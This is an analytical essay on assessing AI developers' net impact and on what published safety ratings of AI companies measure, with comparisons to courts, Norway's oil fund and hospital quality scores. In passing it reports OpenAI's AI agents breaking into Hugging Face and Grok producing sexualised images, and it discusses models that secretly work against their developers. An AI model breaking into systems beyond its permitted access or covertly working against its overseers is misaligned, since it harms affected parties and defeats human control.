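Gan's results also suggest what a company already in the race could achieve by slowing down. If one of the three companies almost stopped its capability research, the others would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same slow pace would cut it to 6 per cent. This supports Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would accomplish "much less" than a joint pause, but reducing the risk by 18 points would still be a huge achievement.

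If a developer slowed down slightly instead of closing, its rivals would not respond at all with Gan's settings, and they would speed up if winning the market mattered somewhat less to them. So the effect of making a developer slightly smaller can't be found by dividing the effect of closing it by a hundred.

### The arguments about Anthropic

Most published arguments about whether a developer does more good than harm concern Anthropic, probably because its founders said they started it partly to be a good influence. Its harshest critics argue that its leaders have brought superintelligence closer, and that their safety research cannot make up for the lost time. Several of these leaders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and helped publish the "scaling laws", which describe how reliably language models improve with more data and computing power. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources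 into language models because of GPT-3.

Those critics add that Anthropic then became another strong competitor in the race. They think its safety research has mostly made existing models better behaved, and so easier to sell, without showing how anyone could control a superintelligence. If safety researchers are short of time, a company that leaves all of them with a year less has to produce a great deal of research to compensate.

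The best-documented part of this case is about GPT-3, which Anthropic's founders worked on at OpenAI. GPT-3 would still exist if nobody had founded Anthropic. Counting it means comparing the actual world with one in which the founders never worked on large language models, and that comparison would assess the founders rather than their company.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said that it trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic may have given up a chance to start the boom itself. But by 2026 it was releasing models that immediately topped independent rankings. Holding back the first model doesn't cancel the pressure that the later ones put on rivals.

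The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the most careful defences of a developer's existence. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, when he wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which judges that Anthropic is good for the world in expectation. He thinks leading developers can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting standards for the industry, studying the most capable models and sharing evidence of danger. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors, and thinks this outweighs its contribution to the AI race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

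Carlsmith gives AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that. He is "less sure than I'd like to be" that the company does more good than harm. He also warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic must ask what its staff would be doing instead.

That warning weakens the arguments on both sides. Without Anthropic, some of its safety researchers might be improving OpenAI's practices from the inside, or advising governments. Some of its other engineers would be making Google's models more capable. If most of these people would have done similar work elsewhere, Anthropic has done less good and less harm than a list of its activities suggests.

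Employees' donations raise a similar problem. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee explained that the company matches share donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their shares. These gifts could pay for a lot of safety research, but their value depends on Anthropic's share price, which depends partly on selling ever more capable models. An assessor who counts the gifts as a benefit also has to consider the harm from the racing that helps fund them.

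Much of the disagreement is about whether other companies would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic, and whether research on today's models will help anyone control much more capable ones. Someone who answers yes to both will probably think Anthropic helps, and someone who answers no to both will think it hurts. Someone who thinks the race would have been slower without Anthropic, but that the research is valuable, needs to estimate the size of each effect to decide.

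### Why the estimates stay wide

Those numbers are uncertain, and a developer's net impact is a small difference between large effects. Suppose the evidence shows only that a developer's racing adds 0.5 to 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that its safety work removes 0.5 to 3. The net effect could range from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 1.5. Better research on one side may not help much. Even if someone proved that the racing adds exactly 1 point, the result could still be a fall of 2 points or a rise of 0.5.

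Most disputes about a company's effects become easier to settle as cases accumulate. Similarly, a town can compare accidents before and after it builds a roundabout, and then look at other towns. But an assessor can't compare many industries that had a developer like Anthropic with many that didn't. There are only a few leading AI developers, they all react to one another, and the catastrophe in question has never happened.

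The people who know a developer best also tend to have the most at stake. Anthropic's staff have seen its launch decisions, but many own its shares. Carlsmith discusses this conflict openly, and decided to accept shares for the time being while he kept thinking about it. Outside critics usually own no shares, but they can't read the internal messages that might prove them wrong, and their reputations may depend on having been right about Anthropic.

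Much of a developer's impact also lies in the future. A company might matter most when it has to decide whether to release a dangerous model or warn the world and stop. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the AI race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any argument for the company that relies on it doing something good that would cripple its business.

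### What a record of conduct can contribute

Judging a developer's conduct helps most here. Suppose Corvane's only benefit is that it might stop at a critical moment, which would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will stop, the expected reduction is 1.5 points, which outweighs the 1 point that its racing adds. If Corvane then breaks several promises that were hard to keep, and an assessor lowers the chance that it will stop to 25 per cent, the expected reduction falls to 0.75 points. Corvane now does more harm than good in expectation, although nothing about its rivals has changed.

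A record of conduct can also show how likely a developer's own models are to cause an accident, and whether it publishes its safety methods in enough detail for others to copy. Sometimes a developer's motives are also evidence about its effects. Ding considers a laboratory that can warn the public about a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders, but a rival may infer from it that it is falling behind and speed up. If the laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the added protection outweighs the danger from extra racing. Its decision to warn is then good evidence that the warning makes people safer.

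This reasoning fails if the laboratory also wins customers or praise by issuing the warning, because it might then do so even when the warning does more harm than good. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic's willingness to publish is much weaker evidence that publishing helped than it would be if Anthropic had expected to lose business by it.

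But even a complete record of what Anthropic did, and why, would not show how its rivals reacted or who would have taken its place. An assessor would learn more about that from OpenAI's and Google's files. Memos there would be evidence of harm if they showed that a launch was brought forward because of Claude, and of benefit if they showed that a launch was delayed to copy one of Anthropic's tests, but in neither case would they show whether Anthropic had behaved well.

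## What do the published ratings of AI companies measure?

Few outsiders read a developer's internal memos, so those who want to know how well Anthropic or OpenAI behaves usually rely on a conduct rating. The best known is probably the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute describes as covering "37 indicators of responsible conduct". Most of them concern conduct, but several record how a company's models performed or whom they harmed, and only one concerns whether the company should be building such models.

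### How the graders reach a score

The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, and arrange it under the 37 indicators. These fall into six domains, such as Risk Assessment (how a company tests its models for dangers) and Information Sharing (what it tells the public). The seven graders, not all of whom cover every domain, then give each company one letter grade per domain. Each grader decides how much each indicator in a domain counts.

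The letters stand for numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the graders' marks, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026:

| | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
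| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
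| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies score lowest on Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute writes that no company scores above a C- in this domain, but the best grade in its table is a D+.

Small differences in score mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed another C+ by 0.02. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart. If one grader had given Alibaba Cloud a D- instead of an F for Risk Assessment, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.7 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.017, and it would probably have overtaken Z.ai.

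Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, xAI, Z.ai and Meta were almost level at 1.17, 1.12 and 1.10. Six months later, Meta had more than twice xAI's score. Some of that gap probably reflects what the companies did. But the institute had also added two indicators and a new grader, and xAI had failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

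### What the indicators are about

The table sorts the indicators into five kinds. The third column shows how much each kind would contribute to the overall score if graders weighted all indicators within a domain equally.

| Kind | Indicators | Share of score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure: precautions a company takes or has written down | 19 | 60% | Testing for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release; safety frameworks |
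| Disclosure: what it tells outsiders | 8 | 17% | Publishing the standing instructions it gives its models; reporting serious incidents |
| Disposition under pressure: what it does, or is set up to do, when safety is costly | 4 | 12% | Treatment of whistleblowers; limits on military use; lobbying on safety laws |
| Results: how its models behave and whom they harm | 5 | 9% | Scores on standard safety tests; major incidents |
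| Stance on building at all | 1 | 2% | Endorsing the 2025 superintelligence statement |

Some indicators fit more than one row. Military use, for example, is partly about policies and partly about whether a company keeps to its limits under government pressure. Moving a few would still leave procedure with by far the most indicators.

A grader can check a procedure without measuring its effects, as a kitchen inspector does. But someone has to choose which procedures to check, and people who disagree about the dangers will choose different ones. One grader complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly, and called their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". This grader seems to think the companies are carefully checking for the wrong things, a criticism that depends on beliefs about consequences.

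How a company acts when safety requires sacrifice is the best evidence of its character, but only four indicators cover it. They show that a company's record sometimes contradicts its written policies. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but Meta has also enforced an agreement that stops someone from criticising the company. The graders found a similar mismatch at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

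The institute says that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". Obeying a law is still conduct, so it is reasonable to give some credit for it. But it reveals less about character, because even a careless company would obey a regulator that can fine it 5 per cent of its turnover.

### The decision to build

Only one indicator concerns whether to build at all. It records whether a company has endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence. With equal weights, going from no marks to full marks on it would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07. The institute organised that call, so it gives companies credit for supporting its own campaign.

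The rules for choosing companies matter more, because a developer that decided AI was too dangerous and stopped building it would probably drop out of the index instead of rising to the top. The institute includes companies that have the most capable models, or that used to have them and are still investing heavily in new ones. It sometimes makes exceptions, for instance to cover each of the three leading continents.

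Several graders accused the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, of racing to build AI that improves itself, at the risk of losing control of it permanently. The two companies still got the highest grade for Existential Safety because they had done more research than the others and had supported more outside researchers.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the index's overall score, so a grader who thinks that racing towards recursive self-improvement outweighs everything else cannot make the overall score reflect that. If every grader had given Anthropic zero for Existential Safety, its overall score would have fallen only to about 2.4, and it would still have ranked first. This helps explain how someone could grade Anthropic for the index and then sign a statement condemning it.

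### Are the outcomes really outcomes?

The institute says the Current Harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of its nine indicators are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of behavior such as refusing dangerous requests. Three concern precautions, namely watermarks on AI-made content, privacy, and protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The last two, both new, cover major incidents and military use.

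Only the incidents indicator mainly measures harm to people, and its graders also consider how the company responded. Researchers found that xAI's Grok had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later it announced restrictions, but investigators found that people could still make such images in a separate app. The number of images is a result, while blaming users and leaving the separate app unrestricted are conduct.

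OpenAI's list includes a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve employees reportedly thought a user's conversations signaled imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI allegedly rejected this advice and only banned the account. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. The graders read about the decision and the deaths together, so they may have shown the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

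The military indicator covers which armed forces a company supplies and under what policies and safeguards, so it hardly measures outcomes. The graders also applied it unevenly. In their written comments, they explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, partly because of the reported link to the Minab school strike, although xAI has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints".

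Current Harms isn't an impact assessment either. It has no baseline for what would have happened if a company's customers had used a rival's model. It leaves out benefits such as cures, and the effect of one company's releases on how fast the others move. It also doesn't adjust for the number of users, although a chatbot with far more users will be involved in more tragedies even if it is equally safe. The institute warns that the domain probably understates the harm because it leaves out hard-to-measure effects, such as those on education and the concentration of power.

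### The ranking without Current Harms

Taking the domain out shows how much the ranking depends on it. Since the overall score is the average of six domain scores, the average of the other five is

(6 × overall score − Current Harms score) ÷ 5.

The institute gives domain grades only as letters, so Z.ai's average without Current Harms can only be given as a range. The institute seems to round scores down, since it gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C even though a C+ starts at 2.3. If so, Z.ai's C- for Current Harms is a score from 1.7 to just under 2.0, and its average without that domain is between (5.28 − 2.0) ÷ 5 = 0.66 and (5.28 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 0.72.

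| | Published score | Score without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.59–2.65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95–2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.38–1.44 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.64–0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 |

The top four companies keep their places, but Z.ai's lead over xAI (0.88 to 0.65) disappears, and xAI could be slightly ahead of both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The two Chinese companies ranked above xAI because of a domain in which xAI failed and their models did fairly well on benchmarks.

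This doesn't show that xAI behaves as well as Z.ai, because removing the whole domain also removes xAI's poor response to the Grok scandal, which a conduct rating should include. A rating of conduct alone would keep the companies' responses, precautions and military policies, and drop only the benchmark scores and the harm itself. Nobody outside the panel can calculate that rating, because the graders don't mark each indicator separately.

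### Promises, precautions and openness

Other raters largely avoid the problem of outcomes by rating something narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, rates what developers have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets more credit for writing "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, while the median was 18. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24 per cent, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

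Stelling and colleagues state that the scores don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The scores also don't measure whether a promise is any good, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything.

Rating companies on their promises can also penalise candour. A company loses marks if it publicly withdraws a promise it doesn't expect to keep, but not if it leaves the promise in place and quietly ignores it. These scores cover Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

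AI Lab Watch (2025) rated seven companies on their precautions against extreme risks. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, worked out what companies ought to be doing and scored them on whether they did it. In July 2025 Anthropic had 27 per cent, Google DeepMind 21 and OpenAI 17, and none of the other four had more than 5. Stein-Perlman weighted each category partly by its importance for safety. Testing for dangers counted for 27 per cent of the score, and guarding against models that secretly work against their developers for 21 per cent. The weights were a matter of judgment, but counting all seven categories equally would have changed the three leaders' scores only slightly, to about 26, 20 and 15 per cent.

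One category gave companies credit for publishing safety research that other developers could use, and it supplied over a third of Anthropic's score. Stein-Perlman scored whether a company published research and supported outside researchers, and didn't try to estimate how many accidents this had prevented. The category therefore didn't measure impact, even though it rewarded companies for helping their rivals to be safer.

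Stein-Perlman warned that some important things were hard to measure, and wrote "I endorse the words more than the numbers". Under the post announcing the scorecard, one reader asked what a score of 37 per cent was supposed to mean. Another asked why there were so many numbers if their author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, replied that the numbers were "much better than nothing". Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover how companies have behaved since then.

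The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates only openness. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. A company gets credit for saying how much water it used to train a model, whether it used a little or a lot. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the average was about 41. The average was 58 in 2024, but some of the fall may come from stricter marking, since the researchers raised the standard for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

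An open company is easier for other people to judge, but it may still be reckless. The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into taking part. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and discussed them with the researchers. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies that didn't, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

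### Where the ratings disagree

| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | Bottom group |
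| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not rated | 1% | Middle group |

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but much lower in AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes in detail how a catastrophe might happen, whereas Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind does better when raters also count its research and its reports on particular models.

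DeepSeek and xAI also rank in a different order depending on the rating. The Future of Life Institute's graders ranked xAI higher, perhaps because it has a safety framework and DeepSeek doesn't. But DeepSeek scores higher on transparency because it discloses more about its models. Both ratings can be right, because a company can be more open than a rival and take fewer precautions. They conflict only if someone treats each as a measure of how responsible the company is overall.

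Anthropic comes first in three of the four columns. Those three ratings share much of their evidence, so they are weaker evidence of better behavior than three independent ratings would be. The graders of the AI Safety Index use SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one domain, and Stein-Perlman's list of safety research for part of another. All three ratings also depend heavily on what companies publish, and Anthropic publishes a lot. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more.

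### Do better grades mean fewer accidents?

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the information it can see, and that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It has to assume that official reports are truthful. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, since companies rarely disclose this, and it admits that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to observe. The evidence also seems to contain some errors. The sheet on Alibaba Cloud lists emergency measures from the company survey, although Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey, so the answer may belong to another company.

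None of the four ratings comes with evidence that high scores reliably go with fewer accidents, and no independent test of this seems to exist. Such evidence would let graders work around gaps like these. Stelling and colleagues say that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, but they assume that a framework's quality is related to how much it reduces risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model works in practice.

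Two cases suggest that a good rank gives little assurance that a company will avoid serious incidents. xAI ranked fourth of eight in December 2025, and the Grok scandal broke within weeks. OpenAI ranked second in July 2026, the month its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But xAI's grade was only a D and OpenAI's only a C, so neither grade indicated that the company was safe. One incident at each company is also weak evidence about the quality of the grades.

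A proper test would have to compare each edition's grades with later incidents, because the graders now mark companies down for incidents and a comparison within the same period would be circular. It would also have to allow for how many people use each company's models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that documented incidents are increasing but that there is no standardised data for tracking progress on matters such as fairness and privacy. The sample is also very small, at nine companies. Even if grades had nothing to do with safety, the rankings by grade and by incidents would have a correlation stronger than roughly 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in 20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

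## Which decisions need which judgment, and what do other fields show?

People could not decide what to do about a developer from its grade alone, even if the grade predicted accidents perfectly. A pension fund, a government and an engineer with a job offer might all agree that Anthropic deserves its C+, but each would need to know something different before acting. Courts, investors and health services have weighed both conduct and harm for decades and have combined the two in different ways.

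### Multiplying harm by blame

When an American federal court fines a company for a crime such as fraud, it usually multiplies a measure of harm by a measure of blame. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the court starts with a base fine, which is the largest of a set figure for the offence, the company's gain, and the losses it caused. The court then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company. The table shows some of the adjustments.

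| What the court finds | Points |
|---|---|
| The company has at least 5,000 employees, and a senior manager took part in the offence, condoned it or ignored clear signs of it | +5 |
| The company obstructed the investigation | +3 |
| A court convicted it of something similar less than five years earlier | +2 |
| It had an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime | −3 |
| It promptly reported itself, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −5 |

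Suppose the base fine is $10 million.

| Culpability score | A company that might get it | Multiplier | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One with an effective prevention programme | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| 5 | One with nothing to add or subtract | 1 to 2 | $10–20 million |
| 10 | A large one whose senior manager condoned the crime | 2 to 4 | $20–40 million |

The company with 10 points pays five times as much as the one with 2 points for the same offence. The multipliers behind this difference come from the November 2025 manual. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) updates the dollar amounts in the fine table, effective 1 November 2026, but mentions no change to the multipliers.

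Even this formula doesn't fully separate harm from blame, because losses count towards the base fine only if the company caused them intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The guidelines offer some protection against outcome bias, since failing to prevent one crime doesn't necessarily mean that a company's prevention programme was ineffective. The court also orders the company to repair the harm where possible, but doesn't treat this as punishment.

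A base fine can leave out the harm people care about most. In 2021, for example, Boeing settled a charge that it had deceived regulators about its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. According to Law Insider's *Base Fine*, a collection of contract clauses, Boeing's base fine was $243.6 million, the amount it had saved by not having to train pilots in full-flight simulators. The number of deaths did not affect that amount, although the settlement also included a $500 million fund for the victims' families.

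A formula like this is too lenient on a reckless company that gets lucky. If the base fine depended only on the damage at Hugging Face, OpenAI might pay little for serious lapses. American courts can also consider harm that an offence merely threatened, but mainly when they choose a fine within the range.

A court might reach a $20 million fine from a $10 million base fine with a culpability score of 10, or from a $50 million base fine with a score of 2. Someone who saw only the final fine could not tell whether the company had behaved terribly or had caused a lot of harm despite its precautions.

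The guidelines make an exception for organisations that operated mainly for a criminal purpose, such as fronts for fraud. The court ignores the culpability score and sets a fine high enough to take all their net assets, so a good compliance department doesn't reduce the fine. Building advanced AI is legal, so no court would apply this rule to a developer merely for doing so. But critics such as Elmore reason in a similar way when they refuse to give Anthropic credit for carefully doing something they think nobody should do.

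### Letting either judgment decide

Norway's oil fund, which invests the country's petroleum wealth in more than 7,000 companies, has refused to hold shares in companies that failed either of two tests. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) set out both tests.

The product test covers companies that make tobacco, recreational cannabis, or weapons whose normal use violates basic humanitarian principles, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. It also covers mining and power companies that depend heavily on coal, such as those that get at least 30 per cent of their income from it. The conduct test applies if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a company contributes to serious wrongs such as human rights violations, severe environmental damage or gross corruption.

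A cigarette company fails the product test however well it treats its workers, and a shirt manufacturer that uses forced labour fails the conduct test. Under this approach, a company can't make up for failing one test by doing well on the other, as it can under the American formula or the averages in the AI Safety Index.

*The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, from the fund's independent advisers, the Council on Ethics, says that exclusions under the product test follow "almost automatically", while the conduct test leaves more to judgment. The council assessed over 1,000 cases in those years. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, excluded 88 companies on its advice. By the end of 2025 the bank had also excluded 65 companies because of coal, without needing the council's advice.

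When somebody else commits the wrong, the council considers how serious it is, how closely the company is involved, and whether the company could have foreseen the wrong and tried to prevent it. In wars, it also asks whether the company supplied something specially adapted for the conflict. Under this approach, a developer that built a targeting system for an army would be more closely involved in a bad strike than one whose ordinary chatbot an officer had used to draft emails.

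The conduct test is also mainly about future risk, so an excluded company can return after it changes its conduct. Norges Bank reversed 20 exclusions between 2015 and 2025.

Unlike an impact assessment, the product test has no baseline. Nobody at the fund has to work out whether smokers would switch brands if one tobacco company closed, or whether selling its shares would reduce smoking. The fund's refusal to hold those shares resembles George's refusal to work on chemical weapons. If Norwegians don't want to profit from cigarettes, the fund's refusal makes sense even if just as many people go on smoking.

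On 7 November 2025 the ministry suspended new exclusions under these guidelines. The council now sends its findings privately to Norges Bank, which can talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them under its ordinary investment powers. Existing exclusions remain unless the bank revokes them. The pension investment publication IPE reported the change alongside the possibility that the fund would have to sell some of its largest technology holdings. A critic could compare this to AI developers that weakened their pledges to pause as those pledges became more likely to require a sacrifice.

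A government-appointed committee proposed new ethics rules for Norway's Oil Fund on 15 October 2026. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the committee wants the bank normally to try to influence a company before excluding it. The fund's ethics council would keep assessing companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The committee would also let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons, if they are based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that the committee would allow financial considerations to outweigh ethical ones.

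The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent but can't invest in the companies that maintain it. A Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy". Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that the government will consult on the committee's report before making its own proposal.

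Defenders of the nuclear exception argue from consequences, saying that the same weapon protects people in allied hands and endangers them in others. Amodei and Hassabis make a similar argument when they say that democracies should lead in AI. A fund that accepts such arguments can no longer apply its product test almost automatically, because someone has to judge which producers make the world safer.

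Neither of the fund's tests mentions advanced AI. If the fund added superintelligence to its list of forbidden products, Anthropic's C+ would not affect whether the fund could hold the company's shares. Under the conduct test alone, differences between developers would matter, but to exclude one the fund would need evidence of a serious wrong, not just a low grade.

### Grading conduct in a contested trade

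Other organisations grade how companies behave within an industry that many people object to. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency* covers 134 arms companies, of which 12 per cent got an A or B and 73 per cent got a D or lower. The grades reflect what companies publicly commit to and how open they are about their policies and procedures. Corruption Watch's *Corruption in defence a matter of life or death* points out that the index doesn't measure corruption. The index also isn't meant to show whether a company should sell missiles, so a company could get an A and still fail Norway's product test.

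The Tobacco Transformation Index ranked the 15 largest tobacco companies on their efforts to make their products less harmful. Tobacco Asia's *Combustible Tobacco Still Main Product* reports that Swedish Match came first in 2022 and Philip Morris International second. Cigarettes and other burned tobacco still made up about 95 per cent of the 15 companies' sales by volume, so a company could rank near the top because its rivals had done even less.

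The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which published the index, got all its money from Philip Morris International. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s Tobacco Transformation Index* argues that the index lacks independence and "enables industry self-promotion". The AI Safety Index is much less open to this criticism, because outside experts do the grading and its publisher campaigns against building superintelligence. A sceptic could still fairly point to Jaan Tallinn's links with both that publisher and Anthropic.

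Even an independent grade can make a harmful industry look respectable. In *CSR Business as Usual?* (2005), Guido Palazzo and Ulf Richter argued that the usual signs of a responsible company, such as charitable gifts and social reports, don't work in the tobacco industry and may even backfire, because the product kills people who use it as intended. They thought a tobacco company could achieve only a limited kind of responsibility, by obeying the law, telling the truth and keeping its promises, and could not credibly claim to serve the common good.

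Their argument allows conduct ratings that are named only for the conduct they measure. A rater could truthfully report that one tobacco company lies less than another, but calling that company "responsible" would suggest much more. Similarly, someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong could accept a grade for "keeping safety promises" but object to the same grade if it were called "responsible AI development".

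People who publish such ratings reply that the ratings improve behaviour. Rossel (2020), in *Encouraging Transformation*, wrote that a good score could help tobacco companies attract new investors and so give them a reason to develop less harmful products. But a score can reward a tobacco company financially only by making it more attractive, which is why critics worry about moral cover.

Transparency International UK's *TI UK Defence Companies Index 2015* found that 33 per cent of defence companies had improved their anti-corruption programmes or made them more transparent. The Italian company Leonardo later rose to the top grade after adopting stricter anti-corruption policies, and PRP Channel's *Leonardo* presented the grade as recognition of the company's efforts. But pressures other than grading, such as prosecutions and new laws, may have caused these changes. Companies also have most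 reason to improve what the graders can see. Transparency International found that most companies scored lowest in the areas where the risk of corruption is highest.

Whether a rating helps overall depends on whom it persuades. Suppose an industry causes 100 accidents a year, and a new rating leads companies to take precautions that cut accidents per customer by 20 per cent. If the number of customers stays the same, there will be 80 accidents. But if good grades attract people who would otherwise have stayed away, and the number of customers grows by 30 per cent, there will be 104. If the rating instead moves existing customers from careless companies to careful ones, there could be fewer than 80.

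The same applies to governments. A legislator who hears only that Anthropic ranked first among AI developers may conclude that the market is rewarding safety, but may conclude that the industry needs stricter rules after reading that the top grade was a C+. The Future of Life Institute made the first conclusion less likely by publishing both its ranking and its own leaders' condemnation of Anthropic.

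### Do hospitals that follow good procedures save more lives?

Most conduct ratings are based on the assumption that good procedures lead to good results. Hospitals are a useful place to test this because researchers can count both the procedures and the deaths. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, publishes how often each hospital follows recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival.

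In a 2006 paper, Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow compared these scores with death rates at 3,657 hospitals, adjusting for how ill the patients were. For every 1,000 heart attack patients, a hospital at the 75th percentile of scores had about 6 fewer deaths within 30 days and 12 fewer within a year than one at the 25th percentile. The difference was only 1 or 2 deaths per 1,000 patients for heart failure, and between 1 and 5 for pneumonia.

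Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year using data from 962 hospitals. Together, the heart attack procedures they studied explained only 6 per cent of the variation in hospitals' 30-day death rates. This is consistent with aspirin working, because most hospitals were already giving it and survival also depends on things the scores left out, such as how quickly staff notice that a patient is getting worse.

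Later research is mixed. In 2010 Werner and Bradlow found that hospitals whose heart attack scores improved also tended to have falling death rates. But in 2012 Andrew Ryan and colleagues found that publishing the scores hadn't reduced deaths from heart attacks or pneumonia beyond existing trends, and had reduced deaths from heart failure only modestly.

In 2013 Daniel Menees and colleagues studied how quickly 515 hospitals opened blocked arteries after heart attacks, another common measure of quality. Over three years the typical wait fell from 83 minutes to 67, but the death rate hardly changed, from 4.8 to 4.7 per cent. Brahmajee Nallamothu and colleagues suggested in 2015 that hospitals had begun treating sicker patients this way, which hid the benefit of shorter waits. Among individual patients, faster treatment was still associated with fewer deaths.

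AI ratings probably predict results less well than hospital scores do. Doctors knew from large trials that aspirin saves lives, but no such trials support most of the precautions in the AI Safety Index. Hospital scores also record what staff did for patients, while many AI indicators record what a company has written down. Factory inspections by Norway's Council on Ethics suggest that this difference matters, since the council's *Work under the various criteria* reports that companies often have good guidelines that their working conditions don't necessarily reflect.

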